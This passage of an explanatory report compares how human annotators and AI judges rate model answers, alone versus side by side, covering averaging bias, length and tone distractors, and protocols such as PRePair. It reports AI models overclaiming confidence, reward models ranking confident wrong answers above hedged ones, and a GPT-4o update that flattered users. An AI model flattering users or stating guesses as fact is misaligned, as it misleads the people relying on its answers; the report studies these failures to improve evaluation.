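lenient = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

A three-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence scores 0 under the strict rule and 0.67 under the lenient one. A ten-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence scores 0.9 under the lenient rule.

Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested which rule fits human labels better. Five language models judged each sentence of the summaries in four collections, and the researchers compared each rule's score with the label people gave the whole summary. In two collections, the average fitted better for all five models. In the largest, HaluEval, the most accurate model's scores correlated with the human labels at 0.47 when averaged and 0.39 under the strict rule. In the other two collections, the average did better for only three of the five models. Neither rule predicted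 the labels closely.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for human mistakes directly. They took summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five models had flagged at least one sentence. An annotator checked 78 of those sentences against the source documents and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful.

The researchers call this tendency averaging bias, but annotators who overlook errors could produce a similar pattern. If annotators apply the strict rule but miss half of all errors, they will accept 50% of summaries with one error and 25% of those with two, so their acceptance rate will still rise with the share of correct sentences. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to ask annotators which errors they had noticed.

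It matters why an annotator rated a wrong answer too highly, because a second answer may draw attention to an error the annotator missed but doesn't make an error they had already seen seem more serious. An annotator who averages quality across sentences lowers the rating no more for a dangerous drug dose in one of ten sentences than for a wrong date, and clearer writing elsewhere can make up for the dangerous dose.

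### Overclaiming and repeated answers

A model overclaims if it expresses more confidence than its record justifies. If it guesses the year a bridge opened and states the guess as fact, a reader sees the same sentence the model would have written if it could answer reliably.

Asking the same model a question twice can reveal overconfidence. If one answer gives 1931 and the other 1934, both without any sign of doubt, at least one is wrong. The annotator can see that the model was overconfident without knowing the right year. The same contradiction between two different models would show less, because one model's confidence might have been justified.

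A developer can turn this into a test by asking many questions twice. Suppose a model claims to be 95% sure of every answer. If that is justified, at least one of two answers will be wrong in no more than 5% + 5% = 10% of pairs. If the answers contradict each other in 30% of pairs, the model is overconfident, even if nobody knows any of the correct answers. Every contradiction contains at least one error, so:

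error rate ≥ share of pairs with a contradiction / 2

This gives only a minimum error rate. In the museum example, the true rate is 20%, but the minimum is 16% if errors are independent and only 4% if they are shared. Frequent contradictions are evidence of overclaiming, but a model can also overclaim while giving consistent answers.

Asking again may also produce the same claims in new words. Before their Nobel experiment, Lee and colleagues compared 60 pairs of ChatGPT answers to questions that people often get wrong. Some pairs came from repeating a question, and others from rephrasing it or asking whether the first answer was correct. They found five kinds of difference, and the most common was a change of wording alone. An annotator learns little about the model's reliability from a second answer that only rewords the first.

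### Does admitting uncertainty cost votes?

Annotators may mark down an answer for expressing doubt, even when the doubt is appropriate. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) counted expressions of certainty and doubt in datasets of human preferences. Answers that expressed doubt lost more often, but annotators also slightly preferred plain statements to emphatic ones. Training on such data would discourage a model from hedging without necessarily teaching it to be emphatic.

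How advisors word their doubt seems to matter. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 people received advice about uncertain events. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) gives examples from sports predictions. People thought less of advisors who began with "I am not sure, but". They rated advice that gave the Chicago Cubs a 57% chance of winning at least as highly as a flat prediction.

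Participants who chose between two advisors instead of rating the advice were more likely to choose the one who gave uncertain advice. A direct comparison therefore doesn't always favour the more certain answer. But people know that baseball games are hard to predict, so a probability sounds competent. They may be less pleased to read that there is a 57% chance that a bridge opened in 1934, because that question has a definite answer and they could expect the model to know it.

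A second answer can also change how an annotator judges a hedge in the first. The annotator has some reason to value the hedge if the second answer contradicts the first, but the hedged answer may just look weaker if the second makes the same claim without hedging.

### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

Flattery is also hard to recognise in a single answer. If a model calls someone's business plan excellent, the plan may be excellent, or the model may praise every plan. A second answer to the same prompt often won't help, because the model may flatter the user both times. A better test is for the developer to submit the same plan twice, once as the user's own work and once as a competitor's. If the praise disappears in the second version, the model was responding to the author instead of the plan.

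Ordinary users see only their own conversation, and when they click thumbs-up they are often judging an answer about themselves. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 used these clicks as an extra reward signal. OpenAI explained afterwards that a thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. It believed the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

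The evaluability hypothesis could explain part of this. A user who has only one answer can easily tell that it is pleasant, but not that it is too flattering. But side-by-side comparisons didn't prevent the release either, perhaps because users noticed the difference in tone and liked it. A comparison makes flattery easier to see, but that helps only if the user wants less flattery.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They spend a lot of time with each new model, so they may have had a better sense than users of how it should behave. The company had no test for flattery that could support their impression, and it released the update because users seemed to like it. It has since said it will add such tests and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests look good.

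OpenAI's account doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs data from that of the update's other changes, which affected how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. The company found that memory made flattery worse in some cases. The episode is therefore a plausible example of what can happen when users rate answers one at a time, but it wasn't a controlled test.

### Model judges and reward models

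Model judges also have trouble with correctness. Findeis and colleagues found that, on the answers with planted errors, GPT-4o chose the more accurate one 63% of the time when a short prompt asked for the better text. It did so 78% of the time with a longer prompt that told it to write its own answer first. The prompts differed in other ways too, but the model's own answer may have helped by giving it a third one to compare. This comparison can't reveal an error that all three answers share, which is a risk if different models make the same mistakes.

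Model judges also respond to citations differently from people. In Hou and colleagues' scientific comparisons, four model judges preferred varied sources more strongly than the researchers who judged the answers. A one-standard-deviation increase in variety raised an answer's chance of winning by 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points with the model judges and by 1.8 points with the researchers. The model judges couldn't open the sources, so their preference can't reflect what the cited papers said. They also disagreed about the number of citations. Skywork strongly preferred answers with fewer, while two others showed no significant preference.

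Reward models can also penalise honest doubt. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes how an unbiased reward model should rank four answers to a factual question, from best to worst: a correct answer stated directly, a correct answer with doubt, a wrong answer with doubt, and a wrong answer stated directly. All the reward models in the study reversed the last two, scoring direct wrong answers above hedged ones. A language model trained with such a reward would learn to state its mistakes with confidence.

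## Length, polish and confident tone: what comparison can exaggerate

The main objection to side-by-side judging is that a second answer makes every visible difference easier to see, including differences that don't matter. An answer's length, headings and confident tone stand out more beside a shorter, plainer one. Each can be a distractor feature, a property that sways the annotator's judgment despite being irrelevant to what they are judging. A developer who switches to comparisons to catch omissions might end up rewarding long, polished and confident answers.

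### Distinction bias

In *Distinction Bias*, Hsee and Zhang (2004) argued that people who compare options overestimate how much the difference will matter to someone who has only one of them. They asked 249 students to imagine selling a book of their own poems on campus. One group read four scenarios, in which 0, 80, 160 or 240 people had bought the book, and predicted how happy they would be in each. Four other groups each read only one scenario. The table gives the average happiness ratings on a scale from 1 to 9.

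| What the students read | 0 buyers | 80 buyers | 160 buyers | 240 buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four scenarios | 1.66 | 3.34 | 6.26 | 8.54 |
| One scenario | 2.18 | 7.14 | 7.57 | 7.86 |

Happiness ratings were 5.2 points higher for 240 buyers than for 80 among students who read all four scenarios, but only 0.7 points higher among students who read one. Part of the 5.2-point difference may arise because students who rated the four scenarios together had a reason to spread their ratings across the scale.

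Hsee and Zhang expect distinction bias only for differences of degree. Students could tell without a comparison that selling no books is a failure and selling 80 isn't. Ratings for 0 and 80 buyers differed by 5.0 points among students who read one scenario and by 1.7 among those who read all four. Students also know what a B means, so when the researchers replaced the sales figures with a professor's grade for the book, reading one scenario or all four gave almost identical results.

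Distinction bias can also lead to bad choices. In another experiment, 65% of the students given a choice chose to recall a failure while eating a 15-gram chocolate rather than recall a success while eating a 5-gram one. Among students given no choice, those who recalled a success with the small chocolate were much happier than those who recalled a failure with the large one (2.41 against −0.71, on a scale from −4 to 4).

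Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021) repeated two of the original experiments with 824 people recruited online (*Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*). The poem-book result replicated, but the result on how people feel after working through long or short lists of pleasant or unpleasant words did not. The researchers describe the overall support as mixed. They didn't repeat the chocolate experiment.

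Most users read only one answer. If annotators prefer a 500-word answer to a 450-word one only because they can see both, training on their choices will make answers longer without making users happier. The safety of a drug dose is different, because it matters whether or not the user notices it. Hsee and Zhang advise against direct comparisons when people choose something to enjoy on its own, but they make a similar exception for a college admissions officer, who should compare applicants to find the strongest.

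### Whether people think a feature should count

A comparison may not exaggerate every visible difference. Li and Hsee (2019), in *Beyond preference reversal*, distinguish an attribute's evaluability from its justifiability, which is whether people believe they should base their decision on it. Earlier experiments set two attributes against each other, so a preference reversal could mean that comparison gave one attribute more weight, the other less, or both. Li and Hsee instead varied one attribute at a time.

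The number of programs a programmer had written (100 or 200) affected people's judgments more when they compared candidates, while a candidate's membership in a minority that faces discrimination affected them more when they judged one candidate alone. Programming experience is a good reason to hire someone but is hard to judge without a comparison, whereas minority membership is easy to see but a bad basis for the decision. Four experiments supported this pattern, including one that independently varied how easy an attribute was to judge alone and how justifiable it was as a reason. A likely reason for the pattern is that someone choosing between two otherwise equal candidates would have to admit, at least privately, why they chose one over the other. Someone rating a single candidate may not notice the influence.

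Applied to AI answers, this theory makes a different prediction for each kind of distractor feature.

| Feature | Easy to judge alone? | Would annotators defend it as a reason? | Where it should have more effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra length | No | Often, because it looks like thoroughness | Comparison |
| Fluent, correct writing | Yes | Yes | About the same in both |
| Confident tone | Yes | No, if the task is to judge accuracy | Isolated rating |

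The last row contradicts the objection. Seeing a confident answer beside a cautious one should help annotators discount the confident tone, but only if they already know that such a tone proves nothing. An annotator who takes confidence as a sign of expertise would consider it a good reason to prefer the answer.

### Model judges and changes of style

The clearest support for the objection comes from tests of model judges. Tripathi and colleagues used MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, with answers from six language models. Four judges, all 2024 models from the Llama and Qwen families, either compared two answers or scored each one alone. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound confident, wordy or flattering. It was told to change only the tone and leave any factual mistakes in place. The judges then repeated their task, and the researchers counted how often the rewritten answer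 now won.

| Style of the rewrite | Isolated scores that flipped | Comparisons that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 9.0% | 35.5% |
| Wordy | 9.3% | 35.2% |
| Flattering | 9.7% | 34.9% |

Larger judge models weren't reliably more resistant. Comparisons flipped more often with the 70-billion-parameter Llama than with the 3-billion one (37.8% versus 32.8%), but less often with the larger Qwen than with the smaller one (32.3% versus 38.0%).

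The labels "wordy" and "flattering" are a little misleading. The wordy rewrite was supposed to use advanced vocabulary and complicated sentences, like one expert writing to another, so it tests more than length. The flattering rewrite was mainly polite and supportive. Tripathi and colleagues also don't report a neutral rewrite, which would show how many verdicts flip after any rewording.

In a second test, the researchers made sure that the answers were equally good. They used 400 prompts, each with a question and three formatting rules that a program could check, such as the number of paragraphs. Every answer obeyed all three rules, and the researchers told the judges to consider nothing else, so the correct verdict was a tie, whatever the tone. When judges scored each answer separately, the scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases, depending on the judge. When they compared the answers side by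 side, they called a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, although they were allowed to do so.

### Low bias or low sensitivity?

These results don't yet prove that isolated scoring is less biased, because a protocol that often produces ties will also flip less often. Suppose the better answer in each pair leads by between 0 and 4 points in the judge's underlying ratings, with the leads spread evenly across that range. If a confident rewrite raises the worse answer by 1 point under either protocol, a comparison without ties flips whenever the lead was below 1, which is 25% of pairs.

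Now suppose isolated scores count as tied when the answers are within half a point of each other. A verdict then flips only if the better answer leads by more than half a point before the rewrite and trails by more than half a point after it. A shift of 1 point is too small to do that, so no verdicts flip, even though the bias is the same. The rewrite turns 25% of pairs from a win for the better answer into a tie, and another 12.5% from a tie into a loss, but neither change counts as a flip.

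Another possible explanation for the high rate of ties in the formatting test is that many answers earned the top score, 7. An answer that obeys every rule deserves a 7, and a confident tone can't raise it.

A better test uses pairs in which one answer is known to be worse. Tripathi and colleagues made versions that broke one, two or three of the formatting rules and measured how often two of the judges ranked the answer that followed them all higher. A tie counted as a failure, so a judge couldn't do well by ignoring differences. When the tone was left unchanged, both comparison and isolated scoring usually identified the better answer, especially when the other broke several rules. When the researchers made only the worse answer sound more confident, comparisons became much less accurate if that answer broke one or two rules, while isolated scores were about as accurate as before.

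Isolated scoring was less biased on this task, but formatting should be easy to judge alone. The same judges might resist a confident tone and still overlook a missing drug warning.

Isolated scores looked less trustworthy on open-ended questions. The researchers ranked the six MT-Bench models under each protocol, then rewrote the answers of the three lowest-ranked models to sound more confident. Those models climbed sharply in the ranking from comparisons and moved less in the ranking from isolated scores. But the isolated scores had put GPT-4 in the bottom three before the rewriting, and it was the strongest of the six by most other measures. The smaller movement therefore doesn't show that the ranking from isolated scores was accurate.

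### Deceptive pairs and ordinary pairs

An earlier study, *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024), tested model judges against human verdicts on two kinds of answer pairs. It took 319 deceptive pairs from a benchmark called LLMBar, in which one answer followed the instruction and the other looked good but didn't. For ordinary pairs, it used 1,131 human judgments of MT-Bench answers. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human verdict.

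| Judge | Deceptive pairs, isolated scores | Deceptive pairs, comparison | Ordinary pairs, isolated scores | Ordinary pairs, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

All four judges were more accurate with isolated scores on deceptive pairs and with comparisons on ordinary ones. On deceptive pairs, GPT-3.5 Turbo's comparisons were right only 36.1% of the time, which is worse than guessing, so something about the bad answers must have biased it towards them. Its isolated scores were right 52.4% of the time, which is close to chance. Scoring answers alone removed the bias but didn't enable the judge to recognise the better answer.

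Ties don't explain why isolated scores did better on deceptive pairs. For those pairs, Jeong and colleagues used probability-weighted scores, as Tripathi and colleagues did, so exact ties would be rare. For ordinary pairs, they used the score the judge wrote down, which can easily be the same for both answers. Some of the lead comparisons had on ordinary pairs may therefore come from coarse scores.

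Better judges also lost less accuracy by comparing answers. On deceptive pairs, GPT-4o lost only 1.9 percentage points, or six pairs out of 319, which could easily be chance. GPT-4o is already an old model, so developers should measure this gap again for any judge they use now.

Which protocol is more accurate overall depends on how many pairs are deceptive. If isolated scores lead by a points on deceptive pairs and comparisons lead by c points on ordinary pairs, isolated scores are better overall when:

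share of deceptive pairs > c / (a + c)

The threshold is 5.5 / (10.0 + 5.5), or about 35%, for GPT-4o mini and about 90% for GPT-4o. Both thresholds would be lower if the isolated scores on ordinary pairs had been finer-grained. The share of deceptive pairs can grow during training, because training a language model on a judge's verdicts reinforces whatever misleads the judge.

Jeong and colleagues asked judges comparing two answers to explain the strengths and weaknesses of each, then read 100 explanations that had ended in a wrong verdict. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer but chose it anyway. Asking for an explanation before the verdict didn't help most judges, and it lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy on deceptive pairs from 68.0% to 63.0%. Having the judge write separate notes on each answer before comparing them worked better.

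### Length

People may not react to style as these models did. The largest sets of data on people's reactions come from public sites where visitors compare answers, and most of that data concerns length.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a correction for style on Arena. LMSYS, the research group that started the site, added style features to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)

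The β values are the strengths of the two models. Each z is the difference between the answers on one style feature, and each γ is the weight that voters give to that feature. For length, z starts from this ratio:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing the difference in length by the two answers' combined length makes it proportional. Ignoring the sign, a difference of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) gives a ratio of 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. LMSYS then normalised the ratios to compare the weights of different features.

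Length had by far the largest weight, at 0.249. If the normalisation expresses each difference in standard deviations, as is usual, a model whose answer is one standard deviation longer beats an equally strong model about 56% of the time. Correcting for length and formatting moved GPT-4o mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

Very large differences in length matter more. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application that sometimes asks users to compare their current model's answer with another model's. An answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 English words) shorter than the other answer, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. After Scale AI corrected for length alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from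 fifth to tenth.

These figures may overstate how much voters like length for its own sake, because a longer answer may also contain more useful information. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning problem, where explaining the steps can make an answer both longer and better. In such cases, correcting for length also removes some of the credit for quality. Only an experiment that adds padding without changing the content could separate the effect of length from the effect of quality.

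The sites also have no ratings of the same answers judged alone, so they can't show that comparing makes length matter more. Bansal and colleagues found no preference for longer answers under either protocol, but the answers were about 50 words long, which left little room for padding.

The prediction that comparison increases the effect of length on people's judgments therefore remains open, as does the earlier, more hopeful prediction that comparison helps annotators notice padding. The votes don't support the hopeful prediction, since longer answers usually won, but they don't refute it either, because the answers also differed in content. The results for model judges don't settle the matter, because the wordy rewrites changed the vocabulary as well as the length.

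### Fluency and formatting

Formatting seems to matter much less than length. In the LMSYS regression, the weights were 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, so much of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for the longer answers that contain them.

Missing formatting can still lower a model's ranking. Scale AI's application displayed model outputs as they were returned, and two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, often returned text without consistent formatting. When Scale AI corrected for formatting alone, o3 rose from ninth place to fifth. Users may have found its unformatted answers harder to read. If so, formatting was part of the quality they were judging and not just a distraction.

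Grammar matters a lot when people compare answers. In Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance* (2025), judges including crowdworkers and language models rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. When Wu and Aji asked for separate ratings of several qualities instead of one overall verdict, the language models became noticeably better at assessing factual accuracy, but the crowdworkers' judgments didn't significantly improve.

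The prediction was that comparing answers would leave the effect of fluency about the same and give more weight to qualities that are harder to judge. Nothing here contradicts the first part, but none of these studies measured how much the same grammatical mistakes lower ratings when people see only one answer. The second part is wrong in at least some cases, because factual accuracy can count for less than grammar even in a comparison. A developer therefore can't assume that people who see a second answer will give accuracy more weight than grammar.

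### Tone

In 2025 Arena, then called LMArena, extended its style correction to emotional tone. A language model sorted answers into five groups, from very negative to very positive. Arena reports that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, but only 54% of the time, perhaps because some users had asked the model to insult them.

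In LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, tone had far less weight once the regression controlled for length, formatting and the strength of each model. The weight was 0.0285 for a very positive tone and −0.0428 for a negative one, compared with 0.2381 for length. Most of the 64% may therefore reflect which models write enthusiastic answers and how long those answers are.

This correction measures warmth, and an answer can be cheerful without being confident. There is less evidence about confidence, and it is mixed. Hosking and colleagues found that annotators missed more errors in assertive answers even with two answers in view. In Gaertig and Simmons's experiments, however, uncertain advice did better when people chose between advisors than when they rated the advice. That result agrees with Li and Hsee's theory, though it comes from sports predictions, not AI answers.

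The prediction about confident tone clearly fails for the model judges that Tripathi and colleagues tested. The judges were told to assess only formatting, so a confident tone was irrelevant to the task and easy to recognise. According to the theory, it should have affected isolated scores more than comparisons, but it affected comparisons more. Justifiability may work differently in language models, which don't necessarily avoid choices that would be embarrassing to defend. Developers therefore can't use results from model judges to predict how tone will affect human annotators, or the reverse.

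### Distractors that exist only in a comparison

Some distractor features, such as speed, come from the comparison itself. Scale AI's application writes both answers on the screen at the same time, so users can see which model is slower. After the other corrections, slower answers won more often. Scale AI suspects users take a longer wait as a sign of more careful thought, but the slower answers may also have been better in ways the regression didn't capture.

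Comparison can also exaggerate the effect of an answer's position. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons in March 2026. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. When Arena started counting these votes in its rankings in May 2026, it added a term to the regression for each bias.

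LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind the site's rankings, adjusts for style the same way, by adding terms to a Bradley–Terry model. These terms can correct a ranking of models, but they don't change the votes. A reward model trained on the raw votes will still give higher scores to whatever the voters preferred, including length. Position is easier to deal with, because a developer can show each answer on the left half the time.

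## Protocols that give hard-to-judge qualities more weight

To give a hard-to-judge quality more weight, a developer has to change what annotators see or the questions they answer. The right change depends on whether annotators lack a standard to judge by, miss a flaw, or notice it and still prefer the answer that has it.

### Giving isolated ratings a scale

A developer who wants to keep having annotators rate answers one at a time can show them what good and bad levels of a quality look like. The best evidence that this should work is Hsee's CD changer experiment, in which telling students the range of distortion values removed the preference reversal. For written answers, annotators need examples instead of a range.

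For each kind of task, the developer picks an example answer for each of several points on the scale and explains each score in a sentence. One set of examples can work for thousands of prompts. For questions about medicines, the example of a 4 might recommend a suitable drug and dose but ignore the user's other medicines, while the example of a 6 also covers interactions with them. The developer can also state what is typical, such as the share of answers that mention interactions.

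A reference answer is more specific, since it shows what would earn the top score on a particular prompt. Judges can use it much like a second answer, to spot an omission or a contradiction. But it takes more work, because an expert has to write or check one for every prompt.

People disagree about scores even when they have a reference answer. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), 15 Korean annotators with half an hour of training scored answers from 1 to 5, using a rubric and a reference answer. The two people who scored each answer gave the same score only 52.2% of the time and differed by two points or more 17% of the time. They agreed most about the lowest score and least about the highest, even though the reference answer was an example of a 5. Nobody scored the answers without a reference, so we can't tell from this study how much it helped.

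Asking annotators to explain their ratings can add detail to a coarse scale. *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (2023) describes a method that uses these explanations to turn ratings in four categories into scores from 0 to 100. If two annotators both choose the second-best category, one because of a clumsy sentence and the other because of a missing warning, their explanations allow different scores. Agreement between annotators stayed about the same after rescaling. The method can't account for flaws that no annotator mentioned.

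Examples help annotators who can see a quality but don't know how to judge it, and help less when the quality is hidden. Someone who has read the example answers will look for a warning about interactions, but still won't know whether this user needs one or whether the warning in the answer is true. If the example of a 7 is much longer than the example of a 4, annotators may also conclude that longer answers deserve higher scores, so the developer should keep the examples similar in length and tone. A mistake in a reference answer does more damage, because annotators will mark down every correct answer that contradicts it.

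### Notes first, comparison second

Jeong and colleagues designed a procedure called PRePair to reduce the bias that model judges show towards attractive but wrong answers in a comparison. It has three steps:

1. The judge reads the prompt and the first answer, and writes notes on that answer.
2. In a separate call, the judge does the same for the second answer.
3. The judge reads the prompt, both answers and both sets of notes, and chooses the better answer.

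The researchers also tried a version in which the judge could see both answers while writing notes in the same format. The table shows how often each judge was right about the deceptive pairs.

| Judge | Comparison without notes | Notes with both answers in view | Notes on each answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.1% | 37.6% | 54.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40.8% | 43.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68.0% | 68.7% | 78.1% |
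| GPT-4 | 77.7% | 78.4% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o | 85.9% | 86.2% | 86.2% |

Writing notes helped little when the judge could see both answers, so the benefit came from writing about each answer alone. Weaker judges gained the most, while GPT-4o got only one more pair right out of 319. On ordinary pairs, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 67.2% to 64.1% with this procedure and GPT-4's fell from 67.9% to 65.3%, while the other two judges tested hardly changed.

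PRePair needs three calls to the model to compare two answers, but the judge can reuse its notes on each answer. Ten answers to the same prompt make 45 pairs. Comparing every pair takes 45 calls without notes, 135 with new notes for each pair, and 55 if the judge writes notes on each answer once.

*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar sequence of steps to measure how well language models live up to a list of values, such as kindness. The judge first reflects on each answer separately, using the list, then sees both answers with both reflections and gives a verdict on every criterion. It judges each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and contradictory verdicts count as a tie. Chang and colleagues report that this procedure reduces some of the judges' biases.

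Nobody appears to have tested PRePair on human annotators. *Intuition First or Reflection Before Judgment?* (2026), a related paper on consumer reviews, examines whether people give more extreme scores when they rate a service before writing a review than when they rate it afterward. One of its experiments compared 137 people who rated first with 126 who wrote first. But they judged services one at a time, so the experiment can't show whether writing notes improves a comparison.

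The procedure may backfire with people, because notes on a single answer are also a judgment made in isolation, with the same blind spots. An annotator without medical training might write that the ibuprofen answer is "clear and complete", then see a second answer that warns about stomach bleeding, and stick to the original verdict to be consistent. Writing notes first could therefore make annotators less swayed by a confident tone but also less likely to penalize an omission. A developer who tries it should let annotators correct their notes after seeing both answers, and check in a pilot that they still give the warning enough weight.

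### Pairs that differ in little else

If two answers have the same length, format and tone, annotators can't choose between them on those grounds. The developer can create such pairs by editing one answer, or have a model write several answers to each prompt and keep only the pairs that match. Ten answers form 45 pairs, so if one pair in ten is close enough, four or five will be usable. Generating extra answers is usually much cheaper than paying people to judge them.

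*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) offers a theory of why such pairs are easier to judge. It makes the ease of a comparison depend on this ratio:

ease = H(|U(x) − U(y)| / d(x, y)), where d(x, y) = Σ|βₖ(xₖ − yₖ)|

U is the overall value of an option, βₖ is the weight of attribute k, and H is a function that rises with the ratio. The top of the ratio is the net difference in value, and the bottom is the sum of the sizes of all the differences, whichever option they favour. Suppose a drug warning is worth 3 points to an annotator, and the answer without it is better by 1 point on length and 1 on tone. The net difference is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 and the total is 5, so the ratio is 0.2. If the two answers match on length and tone, the ratio is 3/3 = 1, the highest possible. If all the differences favour the same answer, the ratio is already 1, so matching can't raise it.

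The theory applies to differences that people can see. Matching removes competing reasons for a choice, but it doesn't help an annotator determine whether a warning is true. Findeis and colleagues came close to this design by using pairs with planted errors. When annotators chose one answer over the other, they still picked the less accurate one nearly a quarter of the time.

Matching also limits what a reward model can learn from the data. Suppose its score is w₁ × length + w₂ × warnings. When both answers are equally long, the length term cancels out of the Bradley–Terry loss, so the model can't learn from the annotators' choices whether to reward length or ignore it. The training data should therefore also contain pairs with the same content and different lengths, labelled as ties or as wins for the shorter answer.

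Some researchers select pairs by how different they are, which is nearly the opposite approach. Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Compare without Despair*, proposed a measure called separability. Two models each answer a prompt five times, and a program scores how similar the answers are:

separability = max(S_AA, S_BB) − S_AB

S_AA is the average similarity among model A's answers, S_BB is the same for model B, and S_AB is the average similarity between A's answers and B's. If the values are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, separability is 0.5. High separability means that at least one model answers consistently and the other answers differently.

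Separability predicts whether people will consistently prefer the same model. Ghosh and colleagues had annotators compare five pairs of summaries of each text. Every pair contained new summaries from the same two models. When separability was 0.2 or lower, most annotators chose one model in some pairs and the other in the rest. At around 0.4, fewer than half did. A developer can use the measure to avoid paying for judgments that depend mainly on which samples the annotator saw.

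Separability can't show which answer is better or how the answers differ. The default similarity score includes a penalty for unequal length, and for some tasks, high separability came largely from one model writing much longer answers. Selecting such prompts could therefore increase the influence of length, a distractor feature. Filtering by separability might also discard the most useful pairs, because two answers that differ only in one sentence about stomach bleeding would score as almost identical. The researchers warn that prompts with low separability can contain valuable information, and suggest giving them less weight or sampling prompts from every level of separability.

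### A separate question for each quality

When annotators give only an overall verdict, they decide how much each quality counts. Developers can instead ask them to judge each quality separately, then combine the judgments by a rule fixed in advance. For example, a developer might average the scores for clarity and completeness but cap the result at 2 out of 7 if the answer contains a dangerous error, so that good writing can't make up for the error.

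The rule can only give weight to flaws that annotators report. Suppose it deducts p points whenever an annotator reports an omission. If annotators report a fraction d of real omissions, and wrongly report one in a fraction f of complete answers, the average difference between complete and incomplete answers is:

effective weight = p × (d − f)

If a protocol deducts 4 points for a reported omission, and annotators report omissions in 60% of incomplete answers and 10% of complete ones, the effective weight is 2 points, or 4 × (0.6 − 0.1). If they report omissions equally often in both, the effective weight is zero, however large the deduction.

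Asking about each quality separately may not be enough to raise the detection rate. Wu and Aji found that it helped language models assess accuracy but made no significant difference for crowdworkers. A person's rating of one quality can also influence their rating of the next, as when Hosking's annotators marked off-topic answers as less factual. Asking different people about different qualities would prevent that.

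*Allocation Schemes in Analytic Evaluation* (2022) gives another reason to divide the work this way. Evaluators score applicants on several attributes, and each can score either all the attributes of a few applicants or one attribute of many. An evaluator who has seen a hundred applicants knows the range better than one who has seen five, so concentrating on one attribute should produce better-calibrated scores. The developer can also shuffle the order of applicants separately for each attribute, so that the same people aren't always scored first, when standards are least settled. Similarly, an annotator who checks only drug interactions in 200 answers would learn what a thorough answer contains. However, someone who sees only one attribute can't notice problems that arise from a combination of several attributes.

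Checking an answer sentence by sentence makes errors harder to overlook, as the side-by-side marking by professional translators suggests. But the developer still needs a rule for how much each error counts. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had annotators label each claim's importance as well as its truth. In AI answers to 85 questions about misleading information on Japanese social media, only 25.2% of the claims answered the question directly. A rule can count errors in those claims as more serious than errors in asides. For medical advice, however, the rule would need a separate category for dangerous errors, since a warning about side effects may be important even if it doesn't answer the question directly.

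Niwa and colleagues also had a rule for combining three annotators' verdicts. A verdict of "supported" or "refuted" overrode "not enough information" because it came with evidence. They used a majority vote only when "supported" and "refuted" conflicted. Under an ordinary majority vote, two annotators who found nothing would have outvoted one who found a source exposing the error.

### Tools and the price of checking

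When annotators can't recognise an error even in a comparison, the protocol has to supply evidence from outside the answers. Findeis and colleagues built a system that does this for AI judges. It selects tools to suit each answer. For factual text, it splits the answer into single claims, rewrites each so that it makes sense alone, and searches the web for support. For code, it runs the program. The judge then receives the results with both answers and chooses between them. If no tool seems useful, the system uses an ordinary comparison.

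On the factual answers with planted errors, search raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 63% to 81% with the simple prompt, but only from 78% to 80% with the longer one. A better prompt can therefore provide much of the benefit without search. Running the code helped more. On answers to 310 difficult programming problems, the judge with the longer prompt chose the working program 38% of the time without tools and 72% with them. GPT-4 wrote the incorrect programs, and the judges may have favoured them because they resembled the judges' own writing.

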